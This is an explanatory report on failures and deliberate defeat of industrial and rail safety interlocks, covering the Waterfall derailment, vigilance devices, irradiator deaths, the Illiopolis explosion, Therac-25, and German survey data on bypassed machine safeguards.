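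Investigators tested the pedal in a Tangara simulator with three police volunteers, chosen because they matched the driver's height and weight. Playing an unconscious driver, they could keep the brakes off in several ways:

- With both feet well forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs was enough. They did not have to wedge a knee or shoe against anything.
- With one foot forward and their legs crossed, one foot was enough.
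- A knee caught under the desk, or a foot caught under the heater above the pedal, also held it.

An unconscious driver could sometimes keep the twist handle in position too, but the volunteers could not repeat this reliably. The investigators then reproduced some of the scenarios in the unused rear cab of a moving Tangara and got similar results.

State Rail, the operator, counted on the guard as another defence in case the driver collapsed. The guard rode at the far end of the train and had an emergency brake. He realised something was wrong only when the train did not slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. State Rail had not trained guards to recognise a speeding train, and in the preceding week 37% of trains had gone too fast on the approach to the curve, so high speed there would not have seemed unusual. Because the guard was such an unreliable backup, the passengers'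 safety depended largely on the pedal.

### Why the driver's legs could hold the pedal

After the accident, investigators measured the forces on the crashed train's pedal and on five others. Setting a pedal took 84 to 96 newtons (N), about the weight of 9 or 10 kg. Once set, a pedal released only when the driver eased off to between 39 and 54 N, the weight of 4 to 5.5 kg.

A rough calculation shows how easily limp legs could exceed this. The lower leg and foot make up about 6% of body mass, and the driver weighed about 118 kg. Each of his lower legs therefore weighed

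118 × 0.06 × 9.81 ≈ 69 N

and the two together weighed about 139 N. Only part of this would have rested on the pedal. With the thigh on the seat and the foot stretched forward, the lower leg is like a beam supported at the knee and the foot. Its centre of mass is about 60% of the way down, so the foot carries about 60% of the weight, or less if the heel rests on the floor. One leg would then press with about 42 N and both with about 83 N.

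The force from both legs is well above the release force of every pedal the investigators measured, but slightly below the force needed to set one. The driver's limp legs therefore probably could not have set the pedal, but they could easily have held it after he had set it. One leg alone is borderline. This fits the simulator result in which one foot was enough with the legs crossed, since crossing them adds some of the other leg's weight.

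It is less clear how heavy a driver had to be to hold the pedal by leg weight alone. The manufacturer, Goninan, calculated in 1991 that only someone over 115 kg could do it. That would be right only if just 30% to 40% or so of the lower legs' weight reached the pedal. If the true share was 60%, a 75 kg driver's legs would press with 53 N, enough to hold most pedals in the measured range. The simulator tests don't resolve this, because all the volunteers were as heavy as the driver who died.

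Nobody had specified a minimum release force. Investigators found force figures only on a drawing for earlier cars, which called for at least 73 N to set the pedal. Mechanics checked the pedal every 90 days by pressing it until a light came on. This confirmed that a foot could set the pedal but did not test whether the pedal would release under the weight of a limp leg.

A stiffer pedal would have only partly solved the problem. On the estimate here, it would have needed a release force above 83 N to release under the legs of a 118 kg driver. Light drivers would then have had to press with more than 8 kg of force for most of a shift, on a control that drivers already blamed for injuries similar to repetitive strain. They would also have had more reason to hold it down with something else. Goninan's lawyers told the investigators that nobody could design a dead-man pedal without limitations,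 and that State Rail's specification had not required one. The first claim seems right, but it is also a reason to fit a second device that works differently.

### Fourteen years of warnings

State Rail had known about the problem since the year the Tangara entered service. In November 1988, one of its instructors wrote to the project manager that the weight of his legs held the pedal down if he put his feet at the front of it, and that jamming his feet under the heater also worked. Goninan replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect. Three months later, it calculated the 115 kg limit.

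Over the next 12 years there were letters, risk assessments and proposals to add a vigilance device, but the pedal's safety function did not improve. A consultant named Anderson, who had warned in 1992 about the pedal on a similar train, told the inquiry that he had repeated the warning for the Tangara in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a vigilance device. The socialist news site WSWS (2003) reported from the hearings that a rail steering committee rejected the recommendation because it believed the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The investigators' tests on a moving train are strong evidence against that belief, and the committee could have run similar tests at little cost.

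Five days after the accident, a driver reported that he could override the pedal by wedging his foot under the heater. State Rail staff treated this as a new discovery.

### Flag sticks under the desk

The investigators also found evidence that people had disabled the pedal deliberately. Each cab contained a red signalling flag on a wooden stick, and some drivers knew that colleagues wedged the stick between the desk and the pedal. The underside of the desk in the crashed train's rear cab had wear marks that matched a flag stick, and investigators found similar marks in all 29 Tangara cars they sampled at random. Eight of those cars also had a gum-like substance stuck under the desk, apparently to stop the stick slipping. Witnesses described elastic bands and bags hung on the twist handle, which took only about 4 N to hold.

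Marks in every sampled car suggest that wedging the pedal was widespread. They do not show how many drivers did it or how often, since one person using many cabs over the years could leave a lot of marks. Some may also have come from maintenance staff, though the investigators thought the extent of the marks and the gum pointed more to drivers. They found no evidence that the driver who died had ever wedged the pedal.

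An unconscious driver's leg and a flag stick can hold the pedal with the same steady force, but they require different remedies. Changing the shape of the footwell and the release force can make it harder for a limp leg to hold the pedal. A driver who wants to rest his foot can get around these changes with a different stick, so reducing deliberate defeat depends partly on making the pedal less tiring to hold. A later section covers the wider reasons why people defeat safeguards.

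Requiring movement helps with both problems. On many British trains, the driver has to release the pedal and press it again whenever a buzzer sounds, which neither a limp leg nor a stick can do. The driver still has to hold the pedal down between buzzes, so it also works as an ordinary dead-man control.

### Would a vigilance device have saved the train?

The Tangara had no vigilance device, although several other trains in New South Wales did. The type fitted to the state's double-deck intercity trains was linked to the driver's tasks and the train's speed. A study for the Special Commission concluded that this type would have applied the emergency brakes in time to slow the Tangara below its overturning speed.

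The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver had applied full power, which was probably his last action. It would have stayed upright if it had been about 7 km/h slower. With the 60-second cycle of the freight locomotive described earlier, the brakes would have come on about 10 seconds before the train overturned. Assuming they slowed it by 1 metre per second squared, it would have lost 7 km/h in two seconds, plus the time the brakes took to build up. But the same locomotive also had cycles for use with more than one person in the cab, which allowed up to 90 seconds of inactivity before the first warning. On a 90-second setting, the train would have overturned before that warning.

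The Waterfall investigators concluded that a vigilance device is not a completely reliable substitute or backup for a dead-man control. A dead-man pedal applies the brakes as soon as the driver's foot comes off it, whereas a vigilance device applies them only after the driver misses a deadline. On another stretch of line, a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than even the shortest cycle. However, a steady weight can defeat a dead-man pedal but not a vigilance device that requires a fresh press. Each covers a weakness of the other, which is a good reason to fit both.

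### Answering the buzzer without watching the line

Both devices can work as designed even when the driver is awake, or nearly awake, but not paying attention to the line. On 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, came out of a tunnel at 78 km/h towards a sharp curve with a 20 km/h limit. The driver braked too late and entered the curve at 73 km/h. The tram overturned, as it would have at any speed above 49 km/h. Seven passengers died, and 19 people were seriously injured.

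*Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concludes that the driver most likely braked late for the curve because he temporarily lost awareness, possibly in a microsleep, which is an involuntary sleep of a few seconds. He had driven round the curve at least 693 times since the start of 2015. Investigators found no fault in the tram that would explain the late braking, and no evidence that a phone or radio had distracted him. Before the curve, he had needed to do very little for about 49 seconds, the longest such stretch on the network. When he regained awareness, he may have been confused about where he was and which way he was going.

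The tram had no device that could reliably detect a loss of awareness, and most trams and trains do not have one. Stewart (2020), of the rail regulator ORR, quotes the recommendation, which notes that controls that rely on a driver applying force "do not necessarily detect an inattentive driver". A vigilance device with the 60-second cycle would not have helped much either. If the driver's last action had come at the start of the 49 seconds, the warning light would have been on for only the last nine. The buzzer would not yet have sounded, and the brakes would not have been applied for another 11 seconds.

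At Jumperkine in Western Australia, a vigilance device had much more time to act but did not prevent a collision. In the early hours of 24 December 2019, a freight train driver working alone passed a yellow signal and then a red one without slowing. The train hit the back of a stationary grain train, and the driver was killed. The ATSB found that the driver had probably been fatigued after sleeping too little in the previous 48 hours. The driver had also passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours, and so had little reason to stay alert.

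The locomotive's recorder logged every press of the vigilance button. Early in the journey, the driver usually pressed it within 10 seconds of the light coming on. In the last 35 minutes, most presses came only after the buzzer had also sounded. For about six minutes before the red signal, the driver did nothing except press the button. The final press came about 19 seconds before the train passed the signal. The device worked as designed, and because every press came in time, it never applied the brakes.

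Another driver at the same company, Pacific National, had passed a red signal four months earlier. The company's investigators concluded that the driver had probably been in "a state of sleep" while still acknowledging the alerts. After a 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, the US National Transportation Safety Board explained that resetting the device and moving the controls are "highly practiced, nearly reflexive" actions, so a driver drifting into sleep can continue them after losing the ability to interpret a signal. Linking the device to the driving task therefore has limited benefit, since a half-asleep driver may also move the throttle out of habit.

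After the earlier incident, Pacific National's investigators recommended random intervals between alerts, a combination of actions to acknowledge them, and equipment that detects drowsiness from eye closure and head position. None was in place by the time of the collision. Random intervals make it harder to press the button by rhythm. They would probably have made little difference at Jumperkine, because the driver seldom pressed the button early and was mostly responding to the buzzer. A combination of actions seems more promising, though drivers may learn to perform that automatically too.

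The slowing responses were potentially more useful. The device treated a press after 18 seconds the same as one after 2 seconds, so it made no use of the clearest sign in its records that the driver was struggling. A device that reacted to a run of late responses might have raised the alarm up to half an hour before the collision. But that is easy to see in hindsight, and any threshold would have to be tested on ordinary night shifts to find out how often it stopped alert drivers. Carmakers have a similar problem when they try to infer attention from a hand on the steering wheel or a camera image of the driver's eyes.

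### Controlling the train's speed directly

A railway can rely less on inferring the driver's condition by monitoring the train as well. Automatic train protection compares the train's speed and position with what is allowed and brakes if the train exceeds those limits, whether the driver is dead, asleep, distracted or mistaken.

Nine days before the fatal accident at Croydon, a different driver mistook his position in the tunnel and took the same curve at more than 45 km/h, probably close to the speed at which the tram would have tipped over. An alertness monitor would not necessarily have helped him, since he was awake, but automatic braking could have helped both drivers. In RAIB's *Report 18/2017* (2017), a statement on the investigation's findings, Chief Inspector Simon French listed five areas for action and put first technology that intervenes when trams approach hazards too fast.

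In New South Wales, the Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences in case the driver collapsed. The state government replied in 2005 that its operator's passenger trains already met this standard, apart from one class due for replacement. ONRSR's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018) records that the government was counting dead-man controls, vigilance devices and trainstops as defences. A trainstop is a trackside device that applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal. It does not prevent a train from taking a curve too fast, so a train with only a dead-man pedal and trainstops could meet the standard as the government counted it, yet be no better protected against an accident like Waterfall than one with the pedal alone.

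The Commission also recommended automatic train protection, which took far longer. Passengers first travelled under it in March 2019, 16 years after the accident. The version the state chose prevents trains from exceeding their maximum speed and from speeding at high-risk locations. By March 2020, it covered only one type of train on parts of the line between Berowra and Newcastle, north of Sydney. Full deployment had slipped from December 2019 to September 2022, when engineers also expected to finish fitting the Tangaras, according to ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020). The report was the last in a series of public progress reports that began in 2005.

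Much of Australia's freight network still had no such protection when the ATSB reported on Jumperkine in 2024. Instead, an alarm alerted a network controller that the train had passed a red signal. The alarm probably appeared within about two seconds, but the controller began calling the driver only about 42 seconds later, five seconds before the collision. Automatic braking at the signal would have had about 800 metres to slow the train. After the accident, Pacific National put a second person in the cab between midnight and 6 a.m. on the affected routes. This is a sensible interim measure, but a second person may also fail to act in time, as the guard did at Waterfall.

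Automatic train protection works only where it is installed, and drivers still have to look out for people, vehicles and fallen trees on the line. In August 2024, a New Zealand freight driver who had been texting at the controls passed two red signals while a maintenance vehicle stood in the loop beside the main line. The driver had misread the signals and missed radio messages about the vehicle, but nobody was hurt. A vigilance device that checks only for a response would have been little use, because someone alert enough to write a text message can easily press a button. TAIC's *Freight train MR1, signal passed at danger and near miss with HRV* (2026), the report by New Zealand's transport accident investigators, concludes that available engineering controls could have prevented the incident, but that the national operator, KiwiRail, had not fully adopted them.

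## Accidents with defeated or removed interlocks

In the accidents described here, workers and patients died after someone bypassed an interlock or a designer left one out. The wedged pedals on Sydney's trains, by contrast, had no known part in the Waterfall derailment.

Three of the accidents happened at industrial irradiators, which sterilise goods such as syringes by moving them past a rack of cobalt-60, an intensely radioactive metal. Nobody can switch off the radiation, so operators make the room safe by lowering the rack into a pool of water or a shielded pit. Interlocks are supposed to keep people out whenever the rack is up. Without treatment, a whole-body radiation dose of about 4 grays (Gy) kills roughly half the people who receive it.

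### San Salvador, 1989

At a plant near San Salvador, a radiation monitor inside the irradiation room controlled the lock on the door. Before going in, the operator pressed a test button, and the monitor had to show that it was working by registering the faint natural background radiation. After he released the button, the door would unlock only if the reading was normal, so it stayed locked if the monitor had failed or the source rack was raised.

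According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in San Salvador* (1990), the monitor's probe failed more than five years before the accident, and somebody removed it. The irradiator should then have been taken out of use, but staff discovered that they could unlock the door by pressing the buttons on the monitor's panel in a way that imitated a normal reading, and this became the "usual" procedure. The door also fitted so badly that it could be opened with a knife blade.

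In the original design, another safeguard required the operator to walk into the room and turn a key there before raising the rack, so that he would see anyone still inside. Someone had replaced that key switch with one at the control panel so that staff could restart quickly after power cuts, which were frequent during El Salvador's civil war.

At about 2 a.m. on 5 February 1989, damaged product boxes jammed the rack above the pool. The night operator tried to free it from the roof and, when that failed, manipulated a switch on the hoist until the panel showed the rack as down. He opened the door in the usual way, turned off the power and went in without using his portable radiation meter. He seems to have thought that radiation would disperse like the ozone it produces and that, as with an X-ray machine, none would remain once the power was off. Unable to free the rack alone, he fetched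 two men from another department, told them it was safe, and worked with them beside the cobalt for about three minutes.

The operator received an average of about 8 Gy, with far more to his legs, and died six and a half months later. One of his helpers lost both legs. The other, who received about 3 Gy, still had a painful foot and a limp afterward. The hospital at first diagnosed food poisoning, and the plant kept running. Five days later the cobalt rods fell out of the damaged rack, and four more workers received smaller doses after someone opened the door the same way.

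The head maintenance technician was one of those four, so the workaround was known beyond the night shift. The IAEA does not record which senior managers knew about it, but the company had left the monitor without a probe for more than five years. In 1981 the supplier had recommended a steel shroud to keep boxes away from the rack, and the company had rejected it because of the cost and the longer exposure times. Few people were in a position to object. The three operators trained by the supplier had left within a year of the plant's opening, the supplier had been in touch only by telephone since 1977, and the country had no radiation regulator.

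By February 1990, the company planned to refit the irradiator to current standards under a licence from a newly appointed authority. The supplier would certify the operators' training and check the Spanish manual by using it to rehearse the procedures. Before the new cobalt arrived, staff would have to demonstrate the safety systems to the authority. If the company failed to correct faults found in later audits, the authority would be told. Any of these checks would probably have revealed a missing probe.

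### Soreq, 1990

The IAEA published its account of the San Salvador irradiator accident in May 1990. On 21 June, an operator at Soreq in Israel walked into the irradiation room while the source rack was still raised. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had supplied both irradiators, and they had the same monitor and door circuit.

This plant still had its monitor, but the operators found it a nuisance. Radiation slowly damages the detector tubes, which then register fewer pulses from background radiation. Eventually the monitor fails its test, and the door stays locked although the room is safe. A technician can compensate by adjusting the sensitivity, but nobody had done so, and the operators occasionally had to repeat the test several times to release the lock. At some point, they learned to create electrical interference that the circuit counted as pulses from the tubes. The IAEA's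 *The Radiological Accident in Soreq* concludes that they did not understand the safety significance of this trick and that management did not know about it.

An ageing tube fails safely because it keeps people out, so the failure does not count against an interlock's performance level. At Soreq, however, operators learned to defeat the interlock because of this kind of failure.

On the evening of the accident, cartons jammed and one of them stopped the rack after it had descended less than a metre. The monitor detected very high radiation and set off the alarm, but a badly adjusted switch on the hoist signalled that the rack was down, so a light indicated that the room was safe. An operator who had been called in from home saw the light and heard the alarm. Standing instructions required him to call a supervisor, and a colleague he met outside suggested contacting the radiation safety officer,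 but he decided to deal with the problem alone.

He later explained that the "down" signal had never been wrong, whereas the monitor had given a false alarm about three years earlier. This gave him some reason to trust the signal over the monitor. But even if he was 95% sure that the alarm was false (an invented figure), he was accepting a 1 in 20 chance of a lethal dose to avoid a phone call. He should also have been less sure because of the jam, since jammed products had trapped racks at several similar plants.

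He unplugged the monitor to silence the alarm. The designers had intended the door to stay locked if the monitor was unplugged, because an unplugged monitor could not pass the test. The operators' trick supplied the missing pulses, so the door opened. The trick would not have worked with the monitor connected, because it would have kept detecting the exposed rack.

His portable meter was broken on the range he had selected, and he did not check it against the test source on the door frame. After about a minute among the cartons, he felt his eyes burning and left. He had received between 10 and 20 Gy and died 36 days later. He had passed the supplier's examination and a four-day radiation course, and the Israeli investigators considered his knowledge of the plant and of radiation protection adequate.

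The supplier then designed a circuit board that filters out pulses from anything except the monitor's tubes, and offered it to all existing customers. It also developed a switch that the rack itself operates underwater, to replace one that relied on the hoist to indicate the rack's position. The plant fitted the shroud, which it had planned to install later that year, and added another radiation alarm on an independent circuit. It also provided a Hebrew manual and personal alarms, and required a second person to be present whenever an operator entered the room. The circuit board stopped this trick from working, but operators would again have a reason to look for another if nobody adjusted the ageing tubes.

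### Nesvizh, 1991

At the irradiator in Nesvizh, Belarus, a deep pit across the entrance passage kept people out, and a motorised section of floor could slide over it. The same key operated the main control panel and the moving floor. When the operator took the key out of the panel, the cobalt rack dropped into its shielded store and the controls lost power. He then used the key at the entrance to close the floor over the pit. This worked much like a trapped-key interlock, because the proper way in required him to disable the rack's controls first.

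Products travelled round the room in linked carriages, which came apart at bends up to three times a day. Each time, someone had to go in and lever the couplings back into place. Restarting meant pressing a button at the far end of the room, checking that the room was empty, leaving, opening the pit and returning the key to the panel, all within two minutes.

In the early hours of 26 October 1991, the carriages jammed again. The operator on duty, a 34-year-old engineer, had worked at the plant since its construction and was the most experienced there. He left the key in the panel, probably to save time on the restart, and apparently crossed the pit by stepping on the motor that moved the floor. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident at the Irradiation Facility in Nesvizh* (1996) concludes that the rack was very probably down when he entered.

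While he was inside, the rack came up. Investigators never established why. Someone may have pressed a button by accident, a component may have failed briefly, or an unusual combination of settings may have powered the drive. After about a minute he felt ill, turned his head and saw the rack. He had received about 11 Gy and died 113 days later. If he had kept the key in his pocket, it would have served the same purpose as a technician's padlock during lockout. The controls would have had no power, and the rack would very probably have stayed down whatever the cause.

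The other safeguards could not make up for the missing key. Stepping on a pressure plate in the passage lowered the rack, but the operator had already crossed the plate when the rack rose. Radiation monitors inside the room sent readings to the control room but were not connected to the entrance or the rack. The room had no alarm to warn him that the rack was moving.

Routine testing had not exposed the weakness. Staff checked the safety systems every month, and an outside organisation had serviced the plant the day before the accident and found it acceptable. Investigators later tested the pressure plate 25 times, and it worked each time. All these tests checked whether the components worked, so they could not reveal that a person could walk round the barrier. It is unclear whether colleagues or managers knew about the route over the motor.

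The plant made the pit larger, moved the motor, and installed an alarm and warning lights in the room. These changes made it harder to enter without the key and easier to notice a moving rack, but they did not make jams less frequent. The IAEA also recommended redesigning transport systems to jam less often and to lower the rack automatically when a jam occurs.

### Illiopolis, 2004

At the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, the designers had built a way to defeat a safety interlock into the process. The plant made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure in large reactors. Each reactor was emptied through a valve at the bottom, which an interlock kept closed whenever the pressure inside was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi), because opening it then would release vinyl chloride into the building.

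The interlock conflicted with an emergency procedure. If a reactor's pressure rose dangerously and cooling failed to bring it down, operators were supposed to connect the reactor to an empty one, which meant opening the bottom valve at high pressure. The plant's former owner, Borden Chemical, therefore provided an emergency air hose that bypassed the interlock. A supervisor had to authorise its use but did not have to be present, and the equipment kept no record of its use.

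On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning an empty reactor, D306. He next had to go down to the lower level and drain the washing water. *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, reconstructs what probably followed. He went by mistake to D310, which was in the same position in the next group of four reactors and was mid-batch at about 70 psi. Its bottom valve would not open. Believing that he was at D306, he probably took this for a fault, connected the air hose and opened the valve. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. Five workers died, including the operator, and three others were badly hurt.

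This was a different kind of error from the one at Nesvizh. Using the hose without permission was a violation, but the operator had no reason to think it dangerous if he believed the reactor contained only water. The interlock had worked as designed, but from where he stood he could not tell whether it was keeping the valve closed or the valve was broken. The lower level had no display of reactor pressure and operators there did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to find out.

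Managers had received several warnings about the hose:

- In 1992, a hazard analysis recommended changing the bypass to make misuse harder. Borden did not make the change.
- In 1999, Borden recognised that opening the valve on a running reactor would have severe consequences, but accepted the interlock, backed by procedures and training, as sufficient protection.
- In 2002, Formosa bought the plant and abolished the post of group leader. The group leaders had known when a bypass was justified and were usually close at hand.
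- In June 2003, an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge emptied the wrong reactor. Managers at Illiopolis heard about it but took no action, because the Baton Rouge valves had no interlock and the two operations seemed too different.
- In February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis used the hose without permission and transferred a running batch by mistake. Formosa retrained the operators and set 1 April as the deadline for redesigning the bypass.

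Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline. Meanwhile, the plant relied on the rule that an operator had just broken. It could have locked the hoses away and given the supervisor the key until staff agreed on a permanent design. That might have delayed an emergency transfer, but emergencies were presumably much rarer than cleaning, and operators had other ways to relieve the pressure.

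By 2007, Formosa had not rebuilt the plant. Events at its other sites show that locks alone do not stop an operator from opening a valve on the wrong reactor. After the 2003 release, the Baton Rouge plant locked its drain valves and gave the keys only to supervisors. The Delaware City plant put two locks on each bottom valve and gave one key to the cleaning operator and the other to the control room. In May 2005, the control-room operator handed over the second key as the rules required, and the cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second lock adds little protection if the control-room operator never sees which valve the cleaning operator is about to open.

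### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

AECL, which had built the irradiators at San Salvador and Soreq, also made the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Its designers had replaced the most important interlocks with software, so no operator had to defeat them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three died as a result. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

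The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

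The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented it from operating with unsafe settings. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on the computer to check the settings, using some software from earlier machines. The company's 1983 safety analysis apparently excluded software errors, even though software had replaced some of the hardware protections.

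In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and corrected it within seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software missed part of the correction. The machine fired the strong beam with the turntable set for electrons. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and the treatment paused. Operators saw such pauses often and could continue by pressing one key. She pressed it, and the patient received another burst. Physicists later estimated that he received 165 to 250 Gy over a small area instead of the prescribed 1.8 Gy, and he died five months after the accident.

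The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but it also had hardware interlocks. This rare comparison is the best evidence that the missing interlocks mattered in the Therac-25 accidents. After the accidents in Tyler, a physicist in Chicago found that students who entered treatment data in unusual ways on a Therac-20 blew its fuses and tripped its circuit breakers. The hardware had been stopping the beam, so the error had been only a nuisance.

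AECL first told hospitals to disable the key used for editing by removing its cap and fixing the contacts open with electrical tape. The US Food and Drug Administration judged the company's notice inadequate, partly because it did not explain the danger. In January 1987, a different software error caused a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and when it was zero the program skipped its check of the turntable's position. Leveson and Turner argue that correcting such errors one at a time could not have made the machine safe. The eventual modifications included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position.

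Software can perform safety functions, as modern safety controllers routinely do, but on the Therac-25 the same computer set up the treatment and checked it, so one error could affect both. The machine therefore lacked the independence that two-channel interlocks are meant to provide.

### Who made the safeguard ineffective

Most of these accidents had causes beyond the act of the person who bypassed the interlock that day. The table lists that act separately from the decisions that made it possible.

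| Accident | What prompted the final act | Who made the safeguard ineffective | Who knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Salvador | Stuck rack | Staff, over several years; management left the monitor unrepaired | Operators and the head of maintenance, at least |
| Soreq | Jammed cartons | Operators, using a shared trick | Operators, but not management |
| Nesvizh | Jammed carriages | One operator, as far as anyone established | Unclear |
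| Illiopolis | Valve that seemed faulty | The former owner, which built the bypass, and an operator who misused it | Management of both owners |
| Therac-25 | Routine correction of a typing slip | The designers | The manufacturer |

Different people could have prevented each kind of defeat. At Soreq, a manager who watched the operators open the door for a week would probably have seen the trick, and a technician could then have adjusted the monitor. At Illiopolis, management already knew that an operator had misused the hose, so more observation would have achieved little. Someone needed the authority to restrict the bypass until the redesign was ready. Hospitals could not have fixed the Therac-25 by supervising its operators, because the operator in Tyler did only what the designers should have expected.

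Four of the five accidents began when a machine jammed or appeared to be faulty. The people involved were trying to get it working again, and a locked door or valve would have seemed like part of the fault. The Tyler operator was doing something similar when she pressed the key to continue after an unexplained pause. An interlock is most likely to be in the way when the machine is behaving abnormally, which is also when people know least about what is dangerous.

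Earlier warnings were common too. The supplier's 1981 notice about jammed racks had reached both San Salvador and Soreq. Illiopolis had a nearly identical incident two months before the explosion, and the first Therac-25 overdose came nine months before the one in Tyler. In each case, people in charge treated the warning as advice, as someone else's responsibility or as a fault they had already dealt with.

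The IAEA said that all the fatal irradiator accidents involved operators' ignorance or negligence about the consequences of breaking procedures, and it produced a training video in response. Ignorance explains San Salvador well, because the operator did not know that cobalt stays radioactive with the power off. It explains Nesvizh poorly, because the operator knew the plant better than anyone, and Soreq only in part. Training would not have repaired the monitors or reduced the jams. The French incident database RELIR gives a broader explanation of an electron-beam accident that badly burned three people. Its report *Three people receive severe radiation injuries inside an electron beam irradiation facility* traces one chain of causes to the design of the equipment and another to the behaviour of managers and operators.

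These accidents show how defeating an interlock can kill people, but not how often it does, because investigators write long reports about deaths and hardly anyone reports a bypass that harmed nobody. At Nesvizh, one jam a day since the plant opened in 1984 would have meant more than 2,500 trips into the room, and nobody knows how often the operator left the key behind. Irradiators caused five reported fatal accidents between 1975 and 1991. With about 160 large gamma plants in the world, that is roughly one for every 500 years of plant operation, or somewhat more often if there were fewer plants in the early years. This is a rate per plant, and calculating the risk of a bypass would require a count of bypasses.

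The same selection makes the features these accidents share less informative than they seem, because plants that never had an accident may also have had jams, manuals in a foreign language and ignored notices from suppliers. Occasionally the record includes a harmless case. RELIR's *Industrial radiography enclosure failure of door interlock* describes a company that ignored a recommendation to repair a door interlock. The interlock eventually failed, and people could walk in without stopping the X-rays. The radiographers' dosemeters showed nothing abnormal, and investigators thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had gone in during an exposure.

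## How often safeguards are defeated, and why

Germany's accident insurers have tried twice to find out how many machines run with a defeated interlock on an ordinary day, which can't be determined from accident reports. The HVBG, their federation for industry at the time, published a study in 2006. The IFA, the research institute of its successor DGUV, ran a survey from 2020 to 2022. Nobody has counted the machines, so both headline figures are averages of safety specialists' estimates.

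### The 2006 study

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires because a full count would have meant visiting about 133,000 companies in metalworking alone.

A total of 940 people completed the short questionnaire in 2004, most of them at training courses. About 65% were the insurers' inspectors or companies' own safety specialists, and the rest were other course participants. On average, they estimated that 14% of protective devices on machines were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. These add up to the study's widely quoted figure of 37%.

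Individual answers varied widely. The study's annexes, DGUV's *Anhang A*, give a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points for permanent defeating, slightly more than the average. Because there were so many respondents, the average has a standard error of only half a point, but the average opinion could still be wrong. If people overestimate because a taped switch is more memorable than a working one, surveying another thousand of them would not correct the error. Inspectors' estimates came to 38% and company safety specialists' to 32%. The specialists know their own machines better, but they also have a reason to think well of their company.

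The longer questionnaire covered 202 machines. Inspectors filled it in only when they found a defeated safeguard during a routine visit or when staff pointed one out, so the sample cannot show how often safeguards are defeated. The largest group was 51 machining centres, which mill and drill metal under computer control behind an interlocked door. Of the descriptions of how people had defeated the safeguard, 73% involved interfering with an electromechanical door switch, most often by unscrewing its metal tongue from the door and pushing it into the switch. About three quarters of the cases required no special tool or key. Defeating the safeguard took 12 minutes on average. The makers of these switches admitted privately that they sold far more tongues than switches.

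Some accounts have since changed what the 37% figure refers to. In its press release on the study, DGUV applies it to "all stationary industrial machines", although the question was about protective devices. The two percentages can differ because a machine with four guards counts as defeated even if only one guard has a taped switch.

### The survey of 2020 to 2022

The IFA distributed a 16-question survey about machines through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 839 people replied, just under 70% of them safety professionals. Because participation was voluntary, people who had recently been in a dispute over a defeated safeguard were probably more likely to reply.

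On average, respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards. On 17.2% of machines, people defeated a safeguard for certain tasks and then restored it. On the other 10%, the safeguard was permanently out of action, which also endangers anyone who doesn't know about it.

| Respondents | Average estimate of machines with defeated safeguards |
|---|---|
| All | 27.2% |
| Wood and metal industries | 39.6% |
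| Energy, textile, electrical and media industries | 23.6% |
| Raw materials and chemical industry | 22.4% |
| Companies with 1 to 49 employees | 37.1% |
| Companies with 250 or more employees | 23.1% |
| A superior had known of a defeated safeguard | 33% |
| No superior had known of one | 22.9% |

Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls. These are shares of respondents, not of guards. Some of the gap may arise because more workplaces have interlocked doors than light curtains. But the order makes sense, since an operator has to open and close a door at each intervention, whereas a light curtain only reacts when someone reaches in.

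Respondents most often associated defeating safeguards with finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up and adjusting (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In all three tasks, workers often need to watch the machine move at close range, which an interlocked door is designed to prevent. Faults also set off most of the fatal accidents in the previous section.

The 37% and 27% figures from the two studies can't be compared directly, because the first is for devices, mainly in metalworking, and the second is for machines in all industries. The second study's closest match to the 2006 sample is its wood and metal group, at 39.6% of machines. A machine is counted if even one of its devices is defeated, so defeating could have fallen since 2006 and still produced that figure. Among the IFA's respondents, 57.3% thought that defeating had become rarer over ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more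 common. These opinions are weak evidence of an improvement, but they seem to be the best available.

### Supervisors, company size and accidents

Of the respondents, 50.7% said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in a company they worked for or supervised, and 16.9% gave a definite no. Those who said yes estimated that 10.9% of machines had permanently defeated safeguards, and those who said no estimated 5.7%. The "accident rate" was 36.8% in the first group and 17.9% in the second.

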